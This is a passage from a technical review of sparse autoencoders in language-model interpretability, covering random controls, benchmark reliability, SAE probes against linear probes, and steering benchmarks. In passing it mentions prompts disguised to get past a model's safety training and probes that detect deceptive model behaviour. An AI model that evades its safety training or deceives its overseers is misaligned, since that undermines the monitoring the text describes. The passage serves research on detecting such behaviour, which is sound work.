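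Chance can explain much of the probing result, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept. For interpretability, the random encoder is the strictest control, because it largely fixes in advance which text activates a latent. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found that the sentences that scored highest along random directions in BERT often had a clear theme. But the auto-interp score did separate the random encoder's latents from those of an ordinary SAE, which averaged 0.90.

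Across two models, three layers and two designs, the ordinary SAEs significantly outperformed the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real. The editing test was barely informative in two of the three layers, where ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact.

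### Faulty scores or faulty latents

Many SAE researchers replied that these results discredit the scores more than the latents, and both teams largely agree. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what a trained model has learned. An early version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title moved the emphasis from SAEs to the metrics.

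Good evidence supports this reply. Bricken and colleagues saw by inspection that latents from a random model were poorer, and the entropy measure showed a similar difference in much larger models. A latent such as the one for errors in code, which distinguished a bug from a misspelled English word, is also very different from a latent for a single token.

However, the reply only works for claims that have other support. Carefully tested latents are still readable regardless of the average score. But the claim that *most* latents in a large dictionary are readable depended heavily on automated averages, because nobody could check enough latents by hand. If a network with random weights can get a similar average, the average cannot show that the latents reflect anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three controls and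 report the gap on each measure, so that readers can see how much of a score comes from learning.

### Testing the benchmarks

*SAEBench* uses eight measures in an attempt to improve on the standard scores. They include loss recovered, auto-interp, sparse probing, RAVEL, and tests of whether researchers can remove a topic from a model's knowledge or separate related concepts. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. The Matryoshka design reconstructed slightly worse than the best designs but did better on five of the eight measures.

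One of those measures tests for feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can reduce the number of active latents by learning one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig". A person reading the second latent's top examples would call it "mammal" and miss the exception. For most designs, absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, even though auto-interp scores and loss recovered generally improved. A researcher guided by those two standard scores would have chosen the larger dictionary without seeing that absorption had worsened.

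In May 2026 Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the benchmark itself. Chanin, who had helped to write *SAEBench*, first scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. The spread gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each scored once, that is unlikely to be noise:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
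| Auto-interp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a single pair of runs would not be enough to trust the 0.03 gap in probing between Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAE and their best control, but they averaged over three.

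The last two tests in the table failed more seriously. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on misleading data, such as a set in which all the doctors are male, and then delete the latents most associated with gender to see whether the classifier judges professions better. In targeted probe perturbation, they delete the latents most important to one category and check that the classifiers for other categories still work. Chanin tracked both scores during SAE training and found that they fell when the tests deleted 500 latents, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to get lower spurious correlation scores when the test deleted many latents. Chanin advised against using either test. Both were among the five tests on which the Matryoshka design had looked best.

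Other tests could distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design three times each, changing one setting between versions. On nine of the 34 scores, a different version did best in each round of training. Only seven scores clearly detected a difference between versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers usually compare designs that differ by about this much, so some of the reported improvements may have been luck.

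The most reliable test was the 113-dataset version of sparse probing. Chanin could not check auto-interp or RAVEL against known features, because the artificial data contain no language to describe. So although the auto-interp score is fairly repeatable, nobody has shown that it rises as an SAE gets closer to the features a model really uses.

### Different runs, different latents

If SAEs found a model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. The older ReLU design was more consistent than TopK. Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, had found an overlap of about 53% in an earlier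 experiment, with less overlap in larger dictionaries. Many of the latents found in only one SAE were still interpretable.

Bricken and colleagues found close counterparts in a second model for four latents they had picked by hand. Those latents came from a far smaller dictionary, so the match is weak evidence about the typical latent in a large one. Latents can also be readable without being reproducible, because two SAEs can divide the same text into different groups that are equally easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's latents are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

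SAEs become more alike when trained on more data, but most of their scores hardly change. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with full versions trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as a strict match only if both the encoder weights and the directions were very similar. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched the full version after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the full version on loss recovered and sparse probing, and in several settings SAEs trained on less data had higher auto-interp scores.

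The auto-interp score also improved in 79% of comparisons when Ghosh and colleagues selected unusually varied activations instead of a random sample, but reconstruction became worse. Someone using auto-interp to decide how to train an SAE might therefore choose less data, or less typical data, and get latents that another run would not reproduce.

Low overlap may exaggerate the disagreement between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and the others contribute little. The unstable latents also tend to occupy the same regions of activation space in each run. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No latent in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.71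 with any latent in the other, but both SAEs have found the same plane. The choice of directions within the plane is then partly arbitrary, which is a problem for anyone who wants to name each direction.

Training on more data may not settle that choice. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree under certain conditions. One condition is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents. It is not known whether a language model's activations meet that condition.

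## Comparisons with linear probes

Random controls can show that an SAE has learned something, but not that what it learned is useful. To test usefulness, researchers turned to the task of learning to detect a concept from labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless. Linear probes already did this well and with little compute. If SAEs are useful, they should produce better detectors, at least in some conditions.

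Kantamneni and colleagues thought SAEs might help when good labelled data are scarce. They did not expect an advantage when such data are plentiful, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B, the model in most of these tests, has about 3,500 entries, and a "dense" probe has a weight for each. With 1,000 training examples, the probe has more weights than examples, so it can usually fit the labels perfectly even if they are random. It may then learn patterns that have nothing to do with the concept. Smith and colleagues distinguished noise, which is specific to the training examples, from spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original dataset but fail elsewhere. More data from the same source removes the noise but not the spurious correlations.

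A k-sparse probe uses only k latents, so it has far fewer weights than a dense probe. Suppose the harmful prompts in a training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones. A dense probe could rely on length to detect harm and then miss short harmful prompts, but a probe limited to latents for danger and violence could not rely on length. Researchers hoped that classifiers built from a few readable latents would avoid such accidental correlations and so do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data that differ in kind from the training data.

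### Early signs of an advantage

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using either SAE latents or raw activations. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), they reported a slight advantage for the latents. The latent-based classifiers did best with max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

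On most of the synthetic prompts, the latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. In Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on a "human" dataset. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, and noted that using latents made the classifier considerably more complicated. They had also trained the SAEs on extra biology text, which a general-purpose SAE would not have had.

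Kantamneni and Engels then tried a wider range of subjects in a two-week research sprint and reported the results in a forum post originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" On more than 60 datasets, they compared SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations. The SAE probes won in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes beat logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, on more than 40% of datasets, and with still more wrong labels, on over 60%. They had no advantage on out-of-distribution data or when one class was much rarer than the other. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

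A win rate can make a new method look more useful than it is. Suppose the best baseline has an AUROC of 0.80 on each of two tasks, and an SAE probe has 0.90 on one and 0.70 on the other. The SAE probe wins half the time, but someone who had to guess which method to use for each task would average 0.80, the same as without the SAE. Only someone who knew in advance which to use would average 0.85. The post reported a similar pattern for small training sets, where the SAE probes won and lost by the widest margins.

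### The test on 113 datasets

For the full paper, Kantamneni and colleagues expanded the collection to 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were simple, such as whether a text contains a certain phrase. Others were meant to be hard, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and Google's published SAEs for it, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

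They compared the SAE probe with five baselines: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a small neural network, a method based on decision trees, and regression on the activations' principal components. They trained the baselines on the activation at the last token of each prompt, from layer 20, where the baselines did best. For the SAE probe, they passed the same activation through the SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents.

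To avoid the problem with win rates, they used a method they called the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. The change in test AUROC shows how much SAE probes would help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data.

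Choosing this way requires validation data that resemble the test data. They didn't when labels were wrong or the test data were out of distribution, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 examples with balanced classes | Slightly worse |
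| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | From none to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| OOD data | Eight datasets with changes such as a new language or altered names | Worse |

On the validation data, SAE probes came out best on 14 of the 113 datasets in the standard condition and on as many as 40 in the harder conditions, but choosing them did not raise the average test result. Smith and colleagues, summarising this work, still thought that sparse probes had an advantage when many labels were wrong, and perhaps when data were scarce. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

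In one OOD dataset, a readable latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed this limitation. The earlier post reported the same problem with a latent for "control group" and attributed it to the SAEs' training data, which were mostly English. The Anthropic classifier had done well in several languages, so this weakness may not apply to every SAE.

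Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the SAE probes had failed because they included irrelevant latents. For three OOD tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by relevance, from descriptions of what each detects, and dropped the lowest-ranked. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, while on the third the probe seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to OOD data, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. The "living room" case suggests that relevant latents can also fail on new data.

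### Combining evidence from the whole prompt

The Anthropic researchers had used the whole prompt, whereas the main tests on the 113 datasets used only the last token. This could have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since a latent might fire on a relevant word early in the prompt but not at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried max-pooling on a random selection of their datasets. The share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

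However, the SAE probes could now use every token, while the baselines still used one. The Anthropic researchers had tried to make the comparison fair by also max-pooling the raw activations, but this is a poor way to combine them. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a probe detects a concept by subtracting the second number from the first. The first token scores 3, which is strong evidence for the concept. Max-pooling takes the larger value in each position and produces (3, 3), which scores 0. Latents suffer less from this because each is supposed to have its own meaning.

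Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to use:

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and v is the direction of an ordinary linear probe. The second direction, q, determines the weight a_t of each token, and training adjusts v and q together. In the example above, v is (1, −1). If q is (2, 0), the first token gets more than 99% of the weight and the score is about 2.99, so the score still reflects the evidence.

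When the researchers added this attention probe to the baselines and used validation data to choose between one-token and whole-prompt methods, the SAE probes' win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. The Anthropic researchers had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier but had not tested it. Kantamneni and Engels later added a notice to their original post saying their results were "now substantially more negative".

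In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that latents often beat linear probes at detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to get around a model's safety training. They summed each latent's activations over all the tokens and recorded only whether the total passed a threshold, but they trained the probe on the last token's raw activations alone. Their results show that latents can make good classifiers, but not that latents work better than raw activations when both use the whole prompt.

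The studies may also disagree because they used different latents, classifiers and datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out these differences. Its explanation is that SAEs can do well in one set-up and still offer little advantage across many tasks.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a closer study of one safety task, detecting whether a user intends harm. The label depends on what the user wants, so a harmful request still counts as harmful even if the model is tricked into answering it. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test, and took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

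The OOD examples came from different datasets and included prompts altered in ways the probes had not seen in training. Some alterations disguised a harmful request or were meant to get it past the model's safety training. Others kept the alarming words but changed the task into something harmless. A classifier that only recognised dangerous vocabulary would therefore miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones.

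The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with several latents did nearly as well as the dense probe on in-distribution data, and with about 20 latents they fitted the training set, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD data. The researchers had expected the dense probe to pick up spurious correlations and generalise badly instead.

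One possible explanation was that the published SAEs had never learned from real chats. The researchers had trained them on general text laid out as user prompts, without replies from the model. Continuing the training on actual chats closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats produced similar results, and adding the prompts used to train the probes made no significant difference.

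Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use everything the SAE had preserved, so its errors cannot come from a limit on the number of latents. With the original SAE, the probe scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data than a probe trained on the real activations, but 0.048 lower on the OOD data. An AUROC of 0.999 means that a probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 1,000 the wrong way round, and a fall of 0.048 raises this to about one in 20. With the SAE that had extra training on chats, the OOD gap was still 0.039. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but did matter for new ones.

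An SAE could match the dense probe's near-perfect score but could hardly beat it, which limits what the experiment could show. The researchers had also used SAE latents to find and remove some spurious correlations from the data, which probably helped the dense probe too. But SAEs also lost in other tests. Smith and colleagues cited work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE features at recognising which questions a model can answer. The forum post *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)* reports a similar result for classifying reviews as positive or negative in two small Pythia models.

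### Why a clean latent can be a poor classifier

A latent can look perfect in its top-activating examples and still miss most cases of the concept. In an invented example, a latent seems to stand for harmful requests. A researcher tests it on 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful:

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 2 | 798 | 800 |

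Of the 40 examples that activate the feature, 38 are harmful, a precision of 95%. If the other two activate it only weakly, the twenty examples that activate it most will all be harmful. But the feature fires on only 38 of the 200 harmful examples, a recall of 19%. A detector that flagged a prompt whenever the feature fired would be right on 83.6% of prompts, compared with 80% for one that never flagged anything. If the researcher counted only whether the feature fires, its AUROC would be about 0.59.

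In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found real latents with hidden gaps of this kind. They tested whether latents could detect the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". Another latent, which fired on forms of "short", supplied the first-letter information instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

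This is the feature absorption described earlier. The researchers found it in every SAE they tested, and none of Google's SAEs for this model matched the linear probe. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and increasing that number tended to raise recall at the expense of precision.

Adding latents to a probe can fill these gaps, but only if the gaps appear in the training data. A probe trained on examples containing "short" can learn to include the latent for it, but nothing in training would lead it to include a latent for an exception that appears only in the test data. This may be partly why the probes with several latents did so well on familiar prompts in the harmful-intent test and worse on new ones.

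Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such misses are. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 examples that activate it, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with auto-interp scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts do not explain these misses, since human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

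Only about 6% of the well-scored latents failed on half or more of the texts, so most readable latents fire on text like their top examples. However, the test is lenient. The researchers had to exclude nearly four-fifths of the latents they sampled, mostly because these fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. The new texts also imitated examples that the latent already detects. A latent for harmful requests could pass and still miss kinds of harmful request unlike any of its examples. On average, latents in larger dictionaries were more likely to miss similar texts.

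### Whether the test is fair to SAEs

Sam Marks, a co-author of *SAEBench*, argued that even a perfect SAE, with a readable latent for everything in the activations, might not have performed best on the harmful-intent test. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that could be false however good the SAE is. Marks valued the negative results, but thought they counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

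A probe on a perfect SAE's latents could still perform worse than a dense probe. Suppose activations are sums of feature directions, x = Σ h_i d_i, and that harmful intent, as the labellers understand it, depends on small contributions from 300 features. If the directions are at right angles and have length one, a dense probe can use all 300 features by setting its weights to w = Σ c_i d_i, where c_i is the importance of feature i. Its output is w · x = Σ c_i h_i. A probe limited to 20 latents has to leave out 280 of the features, even though each latent correctly represents one feature.

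Smith and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in their own post, writing that they were no longer sure a perfect SAE should outperform linear probes on out-of-distribution data. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or their SAEs might have learned those concepts badly or missed them. A perfect SAE would also have latents for spurious patterns, such as prompt length, and a sparse probe could choose those.

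In the same discussion as Marks, another reader complained that linear probes have an unfair advantage. A probe learns from labels for the exact concept being tested, whereas an SAE learns without labels and loses information. The model's own concept of harm might also match the benchmark's in most cases but not all. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would then score worse wherever the two concepts differed. The reader suggested a test based on the model's behaviour, such as predicting from part of a prompt whether the model will refuse.

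Smith and colleagues concentrated on out-of-distribution (OOD) data because they had expected the labels to give linear probes an advantage on familiar data. A member of the team also replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't, whatever the reason. The team member said that a slightly worse result from the SAE would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that it had not found the right concepts. The decision to give SAE research lower priority, the team member added, was based on several failures, not on this experiment alone.

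Both sides have a point, because they are judging different claims. To test whether SAEs are useful for detecting known concepts, it is fair to compare them with the best available method, even if that method is good partly because it uses labels. But a loss to a linear probe is weak evidence against the claim that latents are the model's own units, since the benchmark's concept may not be one of those units.

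Artificial data can separate these explanations, because researchers can test for a concept that is one of the true features, which a perfect SAE would detect without error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built such data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and some occurred only when a more general feature was present. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the latents of the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Marks's objection cannot explain this gap, because every concept in the test was a real feature with its own direction. The researchers deliberately gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, because they reasoned that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. The result shows that current SAEs have faults that make them worse classifiers, but not how much of the gap in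 the harmful-intent test those faults explain.

Marks proposed a fairer OOD test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of this test, in which the language model o1, rather than a person, removed irrelevant latents from their probes. The gains were modest, but they tried it on only three tasks, all chosen because the SAE probes had done badly on them.

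### A success in production and newer designs

The strongest result in favour of SAE probes came from a commercial project. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the researchers could train only on synthetic messages, but the system had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. They cared most about recall, because every miss would let personal information through.

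Researchers trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared classifiers trained on its latents with classifiers trained on raw activations. On real messages, the SAE probe had better recall than all the other probes, including extensively tuned attention probes. It also did better when some of the training labels were wrong. Rakuten put the SAE probe into use. A smaller language model trained specifically for the task matched the SAE probe at marking the exact boundaries of each item and did better when partial matches counted.

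Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in this result, but its researchers wrote that the result surprised them and offered several explanations. The difference between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests. Their dictionary was small for the size of the model, which may have reduced the splitting of concepts into narrow latents. The task was to label each token rather than a whole prompt. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, and on English text alone the SAE probes had no advantage.

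The choice of classifier may also have mattered. The best classifiers for both latents and raw activations used decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. This suits latents, each of which is supposed to have its own meaning, better than the entries of a raw activation vector, which usually have no separate meanings. However, the researchers had also tried logistic regression, and neither it nor the attention probes have this limitation. The result is good evidence that SAE probes can perform best on a practical task, but a single result does not show how often they will.

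The 113 datasets have since become a standard test for new dictionary designs, and progress on them has been slow. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new design clearly outperformed existing SAEs on the probing tasks in *SAEBench*, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the same datasets to compare another new method with six SAE designs, limiting each probe to one or five latents. Such comparisons can identify the best dictionary without showing that it beats a dense probe.

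*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. It recommends sparse coding, an older approach that searches for the best set of active latents for each input instead of using a trained encoder to pick them in one step.

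## Steering benchmarks against prompting and other baselines

In late 2024, researchers began to measure three things that Golden Gate Claude had left unmeasured: how often steering works for a concept chosen in advance, how fluent the replies remain and how well they answer the question, and whether a prompt would work as well.

### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested steering on standard benchmarks. From the dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, they picked 29 related to social bias and political ideology. Two of the benchmarks measure general and medical knowledge, and a third, BBQ, measures nine kinds of social bias. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

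The steering factor, a multiple of the latent's maximum activation, ranged from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's accuracy on the knowledge tests, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Golden Gate Claude was steered at ten times the maximum, well outside the range.

Many latents had the expected effect within the range. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. Turning up a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

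Other effects were harder to predict. The anti-abortion latent also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, whereas a latent about immigration increased them by only 4%. A latent for discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The researchers pointed out that they had chosen latents by the text that activates them, which may not match how the latents affect the output.

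The study covered 29 latents out of millions, and its estimates were noisy because it sampled only ten answers per question. In a small preliminary comparison, prompting affected unrelated answers about as much as steering did. Side effects are therefore not unique to SAEs, but the comparison gave no reason to prefer steering over prompting.

Two other studies found similar drawbacks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more harmless requests. Steering also lowered its scores on factual and reasoning benchmarks, although the model never refused a benchmark question. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared prompting with Goodfire's Auto Steer method and found that steering tended to make text less coherent.

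### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on a much larger set of concepts. The researchers took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with labels written by language models. Typical labels are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". They sampled 500 labels for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. To steer towards a concept with the SAE, they used the latent that carried that label. Taking the concepts from latent labels favoured SAEs, since every concept was supposed to have its own latent, but it also made the SAE results depend on the accuracy of the labels.

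Most of the other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, which cost less than one cent per concept to produce. Half were replies that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary replies from Gemma. The main competitors were:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to work the concept into its replies, and the researchers placed it before each request.
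- **Finetuning.** The researchers trained the model to imitate the replies that contained the concept. They did this by changing all its weights (full finetuning), by training small additions to the weights (LoRA), or by training small edits to the activations (LoReFT).
- **ReFT-r1.** This method, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns a single direction that is meant both to detect the concept and to produce it.
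- **Difference-in-means.** This method subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

For n₊ examples with the concept and n₋ without it, the difference-in-means direction is:

w = (1/n₊) Σ x⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ x⁻

Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) on texts about sport and (1, 2) on other texts. The difference is (4, 0), which scales to the unit vector w = (1, 0). A researcher can detect sport in an activation x by computing w · x, and steer towards it by replacing x with x + αw, where α sets the strength. This method requires no training beyond taking two averages.

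For each concept, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten requests from a public collection and generated replies at 14 steering strengths. They used five requests to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how closely it related to the request (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

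score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method cannot score well by repeating the concept endlessly or by ignoring it and answering normally.

In one published example, the request is to explain natural selection and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model compared natural selection to an artist shaping a sculpture and then explained how birds' beaks evolve. Its ratings were 1 for the concept, 2 for the request and 2 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The model steered with an SAE latent began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described it as an event with enthusiastic participants. Its ratings were 1, 1 and 2, so its score was 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2.

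### Prompting first, SAEs far behind

The averages over both models and all four layers were:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) | Win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
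| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Prompting was the best steering method on average, followed by finetuning. Its lead was much larger on the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07. SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on both models. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that more than four in five SAE-steered replies scored zero, even with the best steering strength chosen for each concept. These SAE scores came from adding the latent's direction. Clamping, the method used for Golden Gate Claude, did worse, averaging 0.088.

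Difference-in-means had the highest average detection score, but its lead over linear probes and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. The detection test may have been easier than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so a classifier could learn to tell the two models' styles apart. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.914. However, the test set included some harder negative examples, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

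Comparing the two SAE rows separates the quality of the latents from the quality of their labels. A latent chosen by its label detected the concept in that label poorly, with an AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead searched the whole dictionary for the latent that best separated the training examples, the AUROC rose to 0.917. The SAEs therefore contained good detectors for many of these concepts, but the labels often pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

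However, better detectors did not make better steering vectors. Using examples to choose latents slightly lowered the steering score, and linear probes, which were among the best methods for detection, were among the worst for steering. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, which fires on unrelated subjects but always promotes the same name, shows how one ability can exist without the other.

AxBench mainly tested one of the four claims made for SAEs, that latents beat simpler tools, on two tasks: detecting a named concept and adding it to a reply. It did not test removing a behaviour, though Wu and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which no other method offered a better trade-off than SAEs for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns) in code. The detection results also bear on whether most latents are readable, since they show that a typical published label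 is unreliable, though a better label might exist. AxBench provides little evidence on whether latents are the units the model computes with, because a latent could play a part in the model's computation and still control it poorly, for example if it normally works together with many others.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. They distinguished input features, which track what the model is reading, from output features, which influence what it writes next. To tell them apart, they converted each latent's direction into the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," turned the latent up strongly,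 and measured:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The token on the list that the model ranks highest has rank r and probability p, and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is P with steering minus P without steering.

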